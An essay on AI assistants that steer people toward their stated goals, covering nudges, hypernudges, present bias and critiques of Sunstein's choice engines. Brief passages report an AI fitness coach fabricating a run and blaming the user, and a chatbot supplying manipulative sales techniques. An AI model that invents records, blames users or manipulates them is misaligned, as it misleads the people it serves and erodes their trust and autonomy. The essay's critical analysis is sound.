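# When AI steers people toward their own stated goals: nudging, manipulation and consent

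## Nudges, stated goals and what AI adds

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people do, without removing any option or materially changing its price. Employers, governments, shops and app designers use nudges, sometimes to benefit the person choosing and sometimes to benefit themselves. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about when nudging is acceptable.

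AI systems give the argument a new form because a person can tell an assistant, in a sentence, what she would like to change about her own behavior, and the assistant can then rearrange her options, act for her, or talk to her about it every evening. Her stated goal is what she says she wants to do or be. Steering is any deliberate influence on her choice, good or bad. Manipulation is steering that is wrong because of how it influences her judgment, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

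### Libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the field most of its vocabulary. In a short paper for economists, *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they described the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food influences what customers take. She has to choose some order. She could choose the one she thinks will leave customers best off, choose at random, or maliciously choose the one that will make them fattest, and Thaler and Sunstein doubted that anyone would advise the second or third. Their longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), adds that she cannot always do what an opponent of paternalism would want, which is to offer customers what they would choose on their own. If the order shapes the choice, then over some range of foods customers have no independent preference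 for her to copy.

Thaler and Sunstein concluded that a form of paternalism is unavoidable. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a cafeteria director who arranges the food at random affects her customers without trying to make them better off. The cafeteria example does show that no layout is neutral.

The director controls the order and wording of options, and what happens if a person does nothing, which is called the default. The general name for all of this is choice architecture. Thaler and Sunstein's main example was the 401(k), an American workplace savings plan. Most employers at the time asked new staff to join by filling in a form, but some enrolled everyone who did not opt out. In a study Thaler and Sunstein cite, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrollment rose from 49 to 86 percent under this default, although employees got the same information and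 could still refuse.

Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may steer people in this way toward what is better for them, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A default that enrolls households in green energy is also a nudge, but it mainly protects other people, so it needs a different defense. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) brought libertarian paternalism to general readers and tightened the definition of a nudge, which has to be easy and cheap to avoid, so placing fruit at eye level counts but banning junk food does not.

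The book also changed the measure of success. The 2003 paper for economists aimed to make people better off, measured "as objectively as possible", while the 2008 book aimed to make them better off "as judged by themselves". The earlier wording lets an expert overrule the customer about what is good for her, which the later wording seems not to allow. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) brought the two closer together by treating people's welfare as the goal and their own judgments as a good though imperfect test of it. It draws a comparison with a GPS device, which supplies the route to a destination the driver names. This is paternalism about means only, because it leaves the ends to the driver. Sunstein has since applied similar thinking to AI under the name "choice engines".

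The criterion is easiest to apply when a person already wants the result, like a heart patient who forgets his pills and is glad of a text reminder. Sunstein treats self-control problems as nearly as clear. A smoker who wishes he could quit is both a planner with a long-run aim and a doer who wants to smoke now, and a nudge strengthens the planner. Such people seem to be common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70 percent said yes, although the question invited agreement by first telling them that many people believe they do. The criterion gives much less guidance when a person would approve of whichever outcome the nudge produced. An employee placed in a cheap health plan may like it, but might also have liked the expensive one.

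Save More Tomorrow, an early scheme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, comes especially close to what an AI assistant might do, because the people it steered had signed up for it. Employees agree in advance that their savings rate will go up with each pay raise. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Because they had chosen to join, we can't infer from these figures how the plan would affect everyone else.

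### The gap between saying and doing

The say–do gap is the difference between people's stated goals and their conduct. Psychologists study it as the intention–behavior gap, often by asking people what they intend and checking later what they did. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the two across 465 studies, where 1 would be perfect prediction. This means differences in intention account for about 18 percent (0.42 squared) of the differences in behavior. For exercise, *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 46 percent of people who intend to be physically active do not follow through.

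A correlation between intentions and behavior doesn't show that strengthening an intention would change behavior. Experimenters can test this by giving a randomly chosen group a treatment meant to strengthen their intention, then comparing their behavior with that of a control group. Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), gathered 47 such experiments. According to Conner and Norman's summary, the treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of the spread between people) and changed behavior by 0.36. Strengthening people's intentions therefore does change what they do, but the change in behavior is roughly half as large as the change in intention. Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. In fifteen further experiments, the treatments did not change intentions significantly but still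 changed behavior by 0.20, which suggests that some of the 0.36 came from other effects of the treatments, such as greater confidence.

Giving something up looks harder than taking something up. In experiments that changed people's attitudes, Conner and Norman report, the effects on behavior were larger when the aim was to do more of something than when it was to do less. And food is a bad case. Green, Mullan and Dorina (2025), in *The Role of Psychological Factors in Young Adult Snacking*, surveyed 323 young Australians and found that the intention to avoid unhealthy snacks did not significantly predict how often they ate sweet or savory snacks or had sugary drinks. I would not lean on that result, though

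The questionnaire covered intentions for the coming week and usual snacking at a single sitting, and nobody observed whether people acted on their intentions. Daily records are better evidence. In the diary study *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating*, people taking a health promotion course fell short of their own healthy-eating intentions on 66 percent of days. The average shortfall was modest, about 10 points on a scale whose midpoint was 50.

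Part of the gap between intention and behavior may arise because intentions change. Jekauc and colleagues point out that they vary from day to day, and cite a study in which about half of the variation in intentions to exercise was within the same person over time. Intentions also predict behavior better when they are stable. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with unstable ones. Someone who resolves at breakfast to eat nothing after ten at night, then orders noodles at eleven, may have changed her intention rather than failed to act on it. Jekauc and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" interventions, which adapt as a person's situation and motivation change, and phone software is well suited to delivering them.

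### Ruth and the late-night orders

Suppose Ruth tells an AI assistant that she wants to stop ordering food late at night. She means it but keeps ordering. The assistant has access to her phone, calendar and delivery account, and could act on her goal in three ways.

The AI could rank and arrange her options, much as the cafeteria arranges its food. When she opens the delivery app at 11:20, the soup in her fridge might appear above any restaurant, and she could still scroll down to everything else.

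The assistant could also act for her or set defaults. It might order groceries at six so that she has something to eat at eleven, or log her out of the delivery account every night at ten. Whether the log-out is a nudge depends on how easily she can undo it. If one tap lets her back in, it passes the 2008 test of being "easy and cheap to avoid". If she has to wait until morning, the assistant has removed an option, and the log-out is a precommitment, an arrangement she makes now to constrain her later choices.

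It could also talk to her, by reminding her at ten of what she said that morning, asking whether she is hungry or just bored, or arguing with her. Sunstein lists reminders and warnings among the tools of libertarian paternalism, but an argument is harder to classify as a nudge. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe a nudge as something that moves real people but that a perfectly rational agent, an "Econ", would ignore, and an Econ would not ignore a sound argument. A conversation can combine a nudge with an argument, for example by giving Ruth a good reason just when she is most tired, and it would be hard to tell afterward whether the reason or the timing had worked.

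### What differs from a cafeteria

The cafeteria director sets one layout for everyone. In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) describe her job as selecting which option to promote and which technique to use. Software can make these selections separately for each person. In their example, Facebook's feed showed a user around 300 posts a day out of some 1,500 candidates. Ruth's assistant could draw on which nights she orders, what kind of day she had had, and which reminders she swiped away.

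AI can also keep adjusting a nudge as the person responds. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term hypernudge for a nudge that software personalizes from data and continually adapts in this way. Yeung's *Hypernudge* (2016) describes using the data to channel attention and decisions in directions that the choice architect prefers. The technique doesn't require those directions to serve Ruth's goal, so a delivery company could use the same methods to sell her more noodles.

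Continual adjustment also challenges libertarian paternalism's claim to preserve freedom of choice. A customer who walks past the fruit has finished with that nudge, but if Ruth ignores the soup, the system can register the refusal, try something else tomorrow, and keep trying after that. Mills and Sætra warn that a person may then never escape the influence, even though each nudge is easy to refuse. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how hard such a system is to resist, but it identifies a weakness in the 2008 test, which covers only one nudge at a time.

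Unlike a salad bar, an assistant can also ask Ruth why she wants dessert and respond to her reason. Her replies give it more information to use, such as that she eats when she is lonely or that her father had diabetes.

Finally, the designer may not know which nudge the system has chosen. Mills and Sætra illustrate this with a restaurant. First, a manager designs a printed menu. Then an app switches between two menus at 5 p.m., which doesn't change who is responsible. In the last version, the company gives a deep learning system its customers' data and the goal of maximizing long-term profit, and the system composes a menu for each customer. Nobody in the company picked these menus or can explain why a particular customer sees one and not another. They call such a system an autonomous choice architect. In Ruth's case, the engineers might have asked only for fewer late orders, and the system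 might have learned that mentioning her father works best.

Mills and Sætra still hold people responsible, because people program the system, decide where to use it, set its objective, choose which parts of the choice architecture it may alter, and shape the data it learns from. That seems right about the objective and the limits. It is less helpful to Ruth if she asks why she got that message on that night, and Mills and Sætra concede that the human designers of such systems may be unable to answer.

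Whether an assistant like this helps Ruth or manipulates her depends on several questions that people dispute separately. Is what she said in the morning a better guide to what she wants than what she orders at night? Does steering her toward her stated goal weaken her control over her own life? What would make the steering manipulative, and would telling her about it stop it from being manipulative? How much does it change what she does, and does she end up better off? Who, apart from Ruth, may authorize it?

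## The case for steering people toward what they say they want

Sunstein has given the fullest defense of AI steering. He sketched it in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it at length in *Brave New World?* (2025), and connected it with the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek in *Liberal AI* (2026).

A choice engine, in Sunstein's sense, is a tool that recommends what to choose based on a person's answers to questions about herself and her preferences. Someone shopping for a laptop might say she wants one that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on battery. An engine that only filters laptops by her criteria saves her time and isn't paternalistic. It becomes paternalistic when it also corrects for a mistake she is likely to make.

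Sunstein argues roughly as follows for letting AI steer people toward what they say they want. Someone always has to present the options in some way. People often choose badly because they lack information or are biased, and their mistakes cause them real losses. Labels, taxes and bans treat everyone alike, so they help some people and hurt others, whereas AI can fit the help to the person. People remain free as long as they can turn down the AI's recommendation.

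### No neutral presentation

Television stations, like the food in the cafeteria, have to come in some order. Sunstein (2024) notes that people are more likely to choose station 2 or 3 than station 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (2015), he adds that customs and the weather also nudge people. He concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, though reasonable to object to a particular nudge.

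Ruth's delivery app already puts something at the top of the screen at 11:20, and the company that runs it has no reason to make that the soup in her fridge. An assistant that moves the soup to the top only replaces one arrangement with another. This defense doesn't cover, for example, messaging her at ten o'clock, because a screen has to show something first but an assistant doesn't have to send a message. Its designers need a further reason for that, such as the likelihood that she will otherwise make a mistake.

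### What a mistake costs

People make some mistakes because they lack information. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) cites a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies, in which at most 0.2 percent of potential buyers opened the license agreement for even one second. Page expects AI to help consumers search, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. This kind of help is the least controversial part of the case, because an assistant can read a contract for Ruth without second-guessing what she wants.

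The bias that matters most to Sunstein's argument is present bias, which means giving too much weight to immediate benefits and burdens. Sunstein calls the future "Laterland", a country that people are not sure they will ever visit. A person who neglects it harms her future self, and economists call that harm an internality.

Suppose an efficient car costs $1,000 more than an otherwise identical one and saves its owner $300 a year in fuel for five years, or $1,500 in total. A buyer with present bias counts every future benefit at half its value. She values the savings at $750, which is less than the extra $1,000, so she refuses the efficient car. The internality is the $500 she loses by refusing it.

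The figure leaves out ordinary discounting. Money that arrives later is worth less because money in hand can earn interest. If the savings arrive at the end of each year and are discounted at 4 percent a year, they are worth about $1,336 today, and the internality shrinks to about $336. At a discount rate a little over 15 percent, the internality disappears, so a buyer who would have to put the extra $1,000 on a credit card at 20 percent would be right to refuse. Sunstein allows for this by reserving the term "present bias" for neglect of the future that no reasonable discount rate can explain.

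One reason to call the halving a mistake, and not just her taste, is that it makes her disagree with herself. If someone asks her a year before the purchase, the price and the savings both lie in the future, so she halves both, compares $500 with $750, and says she will buy the efficient car. At the dealership the price is immediate, so she halves only the savings and changes her mind, although neither the cars nor what she knows about them has changed. Present bias alone can therefore produce a say–do gap in someone who meant what she said.

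Sunstein's defense assumes that John today and John next year are the same person, and that a rational agent adds up his well-being over his whole life. Sunstein concedes that John might regard next year's John as a different person, in which case his indifference to that person would not obviously be an error. Most people plan as though Sunstein's assumption were true, but a reader who rejects it has no reason to count the $500 as a loss the buyer inflicts on herself.

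Studies disagree about whether real car buyers behave like this. Sunstein cites one by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, which looked at what buyers did after misstated fuel economy figures were corrected. Buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 percent, the same weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would value the $1,336 of savings at less than half that amount, about $210 to $520. But Sunstein also cites studies in which buyers switched to different cars when gas prices changed, and others in which clear information about fuel economy made no difference to what they bought. These suggest that buyers were already paying attention to fuel costs.

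The US Department of Transportation estimated that the Obama administration's fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits, of which $529 billion was drivers' own savings on fuel. If buyers already weigh fuel costs correctly, most of those benefits don't come from correcting a mistake, and the standards merely push people into cars they like less. Sunstein finds the behavioral argument for the standards plausible, and says that it depends entirely on the evidence.

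### Why personalization matters

A government that wants to reduce internalities usually has to treat everyone alike. Sunstein opens *Brave New World?* with evidence that this often goes wrong. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use.

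Sunstein argues that a regulator can't tell from an average change in behavior whether people's lives have improved. Suppose a calorie label leads careful eaters to eat a little less, which they had no need to do, while people who struggle with food eat what they always ate and feel ashamed about it. Average calorie intake falls, so the label looks like a success, though it may have made both groups worse off.

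AI could, in principle, help only the people who need it. Ruth's assistant might speak up only on the nights when she usually orders and later regrets it. There is fairly good evidence that uniform measures are poorly targeted, but Sunstein offers much less evidence that AI would target help well. His illustrations are conversations he had with ChatGPT in 2024. When he said that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds, and he found the answer excellent. ChatGPT responded well to a stated preference, but there was no bias for it to detect in this exchange.

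Today's systems are far more capable, but capability alone doesn't solve the problem. The car buyer's refusal doesn't show whether they are giving future benefits half weight or simply dislike the seats. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) suggested an approach to such cases, though he didn't discuss AI. It is to look at what people choose when they are consistent, well informed, choosing actively, free of biases such as present bias, and attentive to everything that matters, and then use those choices as a guide for everyone else.

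For example, suppose 40 of every 100 employees join a savings plan when they have to sign up, and 90 stay in when they are enrolled automatically and have to opt out. If nobody reacts against the default, then 40 want to join and 10 want to stay out however the employer asks, and the other 50 go along with the default. Four in five of those with a consistent view join, which is a reason to enroll the other 50 automatically. This inference depends on the two groups being otherwise alike, as Sunstein acknowledges, and they may not be. People who never get round to the form might have less money to spare.

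An AI system could apply the same method to a single person. It could compare what Ruth picks at noon for that evening with what she orders at 11:20, and see whether moving the soup up the screen changes her choice. This would avoid comparing her with other people, but somebody would still have to decide which of her choices was unbiased.

### Keeping the right to refuse

Choice engines can push gently or hard. A mild one for car buyers might label three models Good, Better and Best, or show one as "Best For You" and let the buyer ask to see the others. A moderately paternalistic engine would put obstacles in front of choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or a question asking whether the buyer is sure. Sunstein calls these "light patterns", in contrast to the "dark patterns" that companies use to trap customers. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid the bad choice or make it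 extremely hard. The engine stops nudging somewhere between the extra clicks and the ban, because its recommendation is no longer easy to avoid.

Sunstein wants to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice, mainly because people care about different things. An engine might rank as best a car that the buyer would never seriously have considered. The car may suit her for reasons she missed, or it may be a bad match, in which case she can protect herself by refusing it. *Liberal AI* also bases freedom of choice on personal autonomy and individual dignity, which would give her a claim to decide even when the engine is right.

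In *Brave New World?*, however, freedom of choice is only a presumption. Sunstein thinks evidence of widespread present bias and large internalities could overcome it, and he defends fuel economy mandates on that basis. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) compares nudges, mandates and leaving people alone by their effects on people's welfare. He argues that nudges are often better than mandates when people differ from one another. The case for mandates is stronger when all or most people err, and leaving people alone makes sense when they differ but are well informed and unbiased.

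If the best argument against a mandate is that people differ, personalization weakens it, because an engine that could tell exactly who was making a mistake could compel only those people. It could let a well-informed buyer choose a car that uses a lot of fuel, but refuse to sell that car to a buyer who gives future fuel costs only half their weight. Welfare might still count against this, since engines make errors and people resent compulsion. But to rule out compulsion even by an engine that made no errors, Sunstein would need the appeal to autonomy and dignity.

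### Mill, Hayek and who knows best

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. Sunstein reads Mill's defense of this rule as mainly a claim that an ordinary person knows far more about her own situation than any official could. Officials who overrule her must rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, and which they may misapply to her even when true.

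Hayek made a related argument against central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He pointed out that the relevant facts about an economy are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular time and place. No planner can collect them all, but prices reflect them automatically. Hayek later wrote that if there were "omniscient men", who knew even our future wants, there would be little case for liberty. Sunstein disagrees and doubts that Hayek believed it.

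If freedom of choice rests on the chooser knowing best, though, its strength depends on whether she does, and AI may change the answer. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on *Liberal AI*, summarizes Sunstein's reasoning in this way: AI can know more than a person does about the gaps in her information, her biases and what she will want next year. (The essay replies that Mill and Hayek also valued choosing for what it does to the chooser.)

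The argument is strongest against Mill's complaint about general presumptions. A calorie label does rest on a general presumption, but a system with two years of Ruth's orders, her calendar and her own account of what she regrets has information specific to her. Her phone now holds much of the information about her that Hayek's planner could never have collected.

But Mill also trusted the chooser because she is the person "most interested" in her own well-being. AI can help an outsider know more about Ruth without making the outsider care more about her, so a delivery company that understood her evenings perfectly would still want to sell her noodles.

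### The dangers Sunstein concedes

Sunstein accepts that self-interested or malevolent people may build choice engines that exploit the biases they are supposed to correct. For example, an employer might automatically enroll its staff in a retirement plan with high fees. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave ten techniques, including showing customers an even more expensive car first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. It added some ethical warnings, which he notes a seller could easily ignore.

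The car buyer shows why personalization makes this worse. Suppose she gives future costs, like future benefits, only half their weight. A seller who learns this can take $600 off the price today and add $1,000 in service fees later. The fees feel like $500 to her, so she accepts and loses $400 before discounting. A less biased customer would refuse, but personalization lets the seller make the offer only to customers likely to accept it. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) also attribute both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms largely to personalization, and regard unsophisticated consumers as especially vulnerable.

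An engine with honest designers could also fail. It might rely on a few crude facts, such as age and income, and so repeat the faults of uniform regulation. It might also be biased. Sunstein cites evidence that large language models show some human biases, and he thinks AI may have others that nobody has named or can anticipate.

Sunstein's safeguards mostly extend existing consumer protection. He suggests that the law might restrict hidden fees and, where they can be clearly identified, "dominated" options, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. He also wants all choice architecture scrutinized for deception and manipulation. These rules would catch a retirement plan that charges more for the same investments, but they would do less about an engine that gives each customer a different, individually defensible recommendation while slightly favoring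 its owner's products every time. A duty of loyalty to the user would address that bias more directly, but Sunstein leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who are legally required to act in someone else's interest.

Governments may run choice engines too, or require companies to offer them. In his November 16, 2026 post *Nudging and Its Discontents*, Sunstein predicts that over the coming decades AI will make governments much better at nudging, "frequently for better" and sometimes for worse. He hopes the bad cases will be infrequent. He spends much of the post answering critics who think nudges distract governments from stronger measures. He says that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that there is no reliable evidence of nudges crowding out other policies.

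He recommends finding out which nudges help people and encouraging officials to adopt them. His example of helping is lengthening people's lives. Most people want that, and officials can measure it, but it is a different goal from making people "better off, as judged by themselves". A government trying to extend lives might steer Ruth away from late-night noodles even if she had never said she wanted to stop.

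## The objection that a stated goal is an unreliable target

Ruth, at least, said she wanted to stop. Several economists doubt that an assistant can infer from this what she really wants. One of them, Robert Sugden, argued with Sunstein in print about what it means to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

### Admitting a lapse without wanting help

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, distinguishes two meanings of a person's own judgment. The first is what the person would choose with full information, unlimited brainpower and complete self-control. In this sense, a nudge might serve Bill even though he has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible. Sugden calls that straightforwardly paternalistic. The second meaning is what the person actually thinks. Tom goes to a business dinner having resolved to skip dessert,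 but gives in when the cart arrives, knowing that he is acting against his better judgment. It makes sense to say that Tom wants to be nudged, but Sugden thinks far fewer people are like him than *Nudge* implies.

Sugden's main example is Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually takes the cream cake. He imagines a questionnaire that asks her why. She might admit that she can't resist. She might equally say that she loves cake and has no great wish to live to be very old, that she'll eat better in a few years, or that her grandparents were all fat and lived long lives. An observer may detect a bias behind each of these answers, but Jane doesn't admit to one. Or she might say that she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but eats it when she is in the mood and doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions, in which case she is content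 with both her stated goal and her say–do gap.

Sunstein replied by distinguishing three types of case. In the first, people already want the result. In the second, people like Tom know they have a self-control problem. He thinks both types are common and that nudges are easy to defend in them. In the third, the nudge itself shapes what people want. For example, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, he has it and is happy with his decision. If the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead, he refuses and is just as happy.

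Sunstein concedes that the criterion doesn't pick out one answer for Thomas, so the doctor has to ask directly which outcome would be better for him. The criterion would still rule out a nudge that people disliked afterward. Sunstein also points to surveys in which strong majorities in six countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy, endorsed nudges toward healthy living.

In his 2018 rejoinder, Sugden objected that Thomas's approval may not last. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how someone frames the choice, the doctor can't use it to decide which frame to use. The people surveyed may approve of healthy nudges because they think others need them, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback.

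Sugden suggested counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves, as a better measure of how many want help. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. It was used about 3,000 times a week, or roughly once for every 900 users. This is weak evidence of how many wanted help, since many of the other users may not have needed to restrain their gambling.

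Sugden accepts that the criterion makes sense for people who acknowledge a self-control problem, so he could accept that Ruth wants help if she meant what she said. Designers still face a difficulty, because an app that asks every new user for a goal will also collect one from Jane.

### The rational agent inside

Sunstein's defense assumes that people often have preferences that they fail to act on by mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who rely on this assumption picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information, limits its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. The steerer must then work out what the agent would have chosen, thereby "purifying" the person's preferences.

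They doubt that the inner agent exists. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Another experiment comes closer to Ruth's problem. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, but someone who has just eaten may also underrate how much she will enjoy a Mars bar next week.

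Infante and his colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, a customer who pays more than she needs to is making a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. An assistant that finds Ruth the same noodles for less can rely on price in the same way, but there is no such objective ranking of apples and Mars bars.

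They illustrate this with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, an imaginary copy of Joe with the same tastes but perfect information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, because no rule of reasoning determines how much pleasure is worth giving up for health. If so, he can take the item in front without error, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria director to discover.

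*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This avoids the implausible psychology, but it is less clear that it helps with the mugs, because a student could make her valuations fit together at $7.12, $3.12 or anywhere in between.

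### Two readings of one refusal

Even if Ruth has a settled preference, somebody has to find out what it is. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) applied Hayek's argument against central planning to policies like nudges. They argued that a planner would have to know what people truly prefer, how strong each bias is, what people already do to control themselves, how the biases interact, whether outside help will weaken self-control, and how all of this varies from person to person.

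Present bias shows how hard it is to identify a true preference. Someone prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year, but a year later she takes $85 now over $100 in a year. She values a dollar delayed by a year at 90 cents when both payments are in the future, but at only 80 cents when the earlier one is immediate. This inconsistency is one reason for calling her impatience a mistake, but she would be consistent if she always used either figure. Economists who want to tax unhealthy food usually assume that the more patient figure, 90 cents, is the true one, and Rizzo and Whitman see no basis for that assumption.

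People can also be too patient. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29 percent of the sample were biased toward the present in decisions about money and 37 percent were biased toward the future. An assistant that urged everyone to save more would push the larger group the wrong way. For food, the figures were 15 and 7 percent, so an assistant like Ruth's would be less likely to make this mistake.

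The 2021 article, a reply to Sunstein, argues that his examples of obvious mistakes assume what they are meant to show. In one, Jones turns down a fuel-efficient car that would repay its slightly higher price in about six months. Sunstein stipulates three facts that a real choice engine wouldn't have: Jones likes both cars equally, plans to keep his car for at least five years, and pays no attention to fuel economy.

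Consider again the buyer who refuses to pay $1,000 extra for a car that saves $300 a year in fuel for five years. Suppose she carries debt at 25 percent interest. Every dollar she spends on the car is a dollar she can't use to pay off the debt, so she should discount the savings at 25 percent:

300/1.25 + 300/1.25² + 300/1.25³ + 300/1.25⁴ + 300/1.25⁵ ≈ $807

In today's money, the savings are worth about $193 less than the $1,000, so she is right to refuse the car. A buyer with present bias and no debt would also refuse. A system that sees only the refusal has to guess which buyer it has, and if it wrongly guesses bias, it will steer a woman in debt into a bad purchase.

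In the simplest case, asking the two buyers a year in advance whether they will buy the efficient car tells them apart. The biased buyer says yes, and the indebted buyer says no. But if the indebted buyer expects to have cleared her debts by then, as she may, she too will say yes. If she is still in debt when the day comes, she will refuse the car, just as the biased buyer does. Her bank statements would reveal the difference, but they wouldn't reveal a non-financial reason for refusing, such as disliking the seats.

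Evidence on real purchases is just as hard to interpret. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel told people what they could save on fuel, using concrete equivalents such as trips to Hawaii, and quizzed them to check that they understood. The information had no significant effect on which cars they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, but Allcott and Knittel also considered whether the buyers had forgotten or distrusted the information.

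Rizzo and Whitman's complaint that policies treat everyone alike is weaker against a system that adapts to one person. In *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, Calboli and Engelen explore how AI could help identify individual preferences, which would make nudges more respectful of people's ends, though they argue that public policy can't simply copy the successes of business. Knowing someone well may still not be enough to choose well for them. Rizzo and Whitman cite the economist Joel Waldfogel's study of gifts, which found that people got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from presents. Friends, siblings and parents all chose worse than the recipient, and only partners and possibly grandparents did about as well.

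Sunstein's safeguard against a wrong guess is that people can refuse. Rebonato (2014), a libertarian critic of nudging, questions how much this protects them in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*. He distinguishes between the nominal ability to reverse a nudge and the practical ability to do so. If defaults and framing are as powerful as their advocates say, many people will not reverse them, including people the steerer has misread. So a designer can't take Ruth's failure to change a default as evidence that it suits her.

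### How stated goals mislead

Rizzo and Whitman are also wary of stated goals, even though relying on them might seem to spare the assistant from guessing what a person wants. Saying "I want to save more, but I am too weak-willed" is much easier than saving, so people may say such things to appear prudent, to others or to themselves, without being willing to give anything up. Ruth, for example, may like to think of herself as someone who cooks.

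Her answer may also depend on when and how the assistant asks, as the snack experiment suggests. Goals also conflict. Econlib (2013) quotes Thomas Leonard's point that while some people make New Year's resolutions to lose weight, many others resolve to work less and have more fun with the people they love. An assistant therefore can't assume that the stricter of two goals is the real one. Ruth might want to stop ordering late and also want to share a pizza when a friend turns up at eleven.

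Most goals are too general to act on without guessing at the details. Someone who wants to "stop ordering food late at night" may or may not mean to include Fridays. Rizzo and Whitman mention a dieter whose plan allows desserts on weekends, and who would seem to an outsider to break her diet every Saturday.

Google's AI coach for Fitbit wearables has run into several of these problems. In *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit*, Abramson (2025) promised coaching "uniquely tailored to your goals and real-life circumstances". Google says the coach begins with a conversation about the user's goals and any barriers to them. Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini* adds that the coach saves what users tell it and uses this later.

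The 2026 TechRadar article *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* collected complaints about the coach. One Reddit user, who walked a dog twice a day, said the coach had asked why the walks were so slow. The user explained that the dog stopped to sniff and pee, and the coach said it understood. It later asked whether the user could "ditch the dog" to speed up the walks, presumably by leaving it at home. Another user reported similar advice about a toddler.

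It isn't clear what goal the dog walker gave the coach. If it was something like getting fitter, the coach had the relevant fact but misread it, treating the dog as an obstacle to the walk rather than the reason for it. People who state a goal rarely think to list everything they would refuse to sacrifice for it.

Information about a person also goes stale. TechRadar's Matt Evans said the coach kept bringing up a minor cold he had had. When he left his Fitbit off for a day, the coach told him he had spent the day recovering. These are anecdotes from one journalist and a few Reddit users, and they don't show how often the coach is wrong. Evans also wrote a fairly favorable review, TechRadar's *I've been using Google Health's new AI Coach for a week*, in which he praised the coach's memory. It had described a short run as a good way to test his lungs after a cold.

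Other complaints concern errors about what users did. OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026) describes the coach inventing an 8.4-kilometer run and then blaming the user for the missing data. In TechRadar's *This is a neverending fight*, a user complains that the app randomly changes workouts. An assistant with records like these could wrongly conclude that someone's actions don't match what they say.

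### Asking again, correcting the record and waiting for regret

Defenders of AI steering can reply that an assistant, unlike a calorie label, can check its guesses about what people want. It can ask again, let people correct its assumptions about them, and steer only the kinds of choices they have regretted.

Asking again works well when a goal is out of date or was too vague. If the assistant asks Ruth whether Fridays count, she can tell it. Asking again works badly when her answer depends on when or how she is asked. Ruth may give different answers at noon and at 11:20 and be sincere both times, so whoever chooses the hour can determine the answer. The assistant could ask at different hours and in different words, and act only where her answers agree. That would come close to what Sugden calls a context-independent preference, and he accepts that a steerer may aim to satisfy those. Where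 her answers keep disagreeing, further questions won't help.

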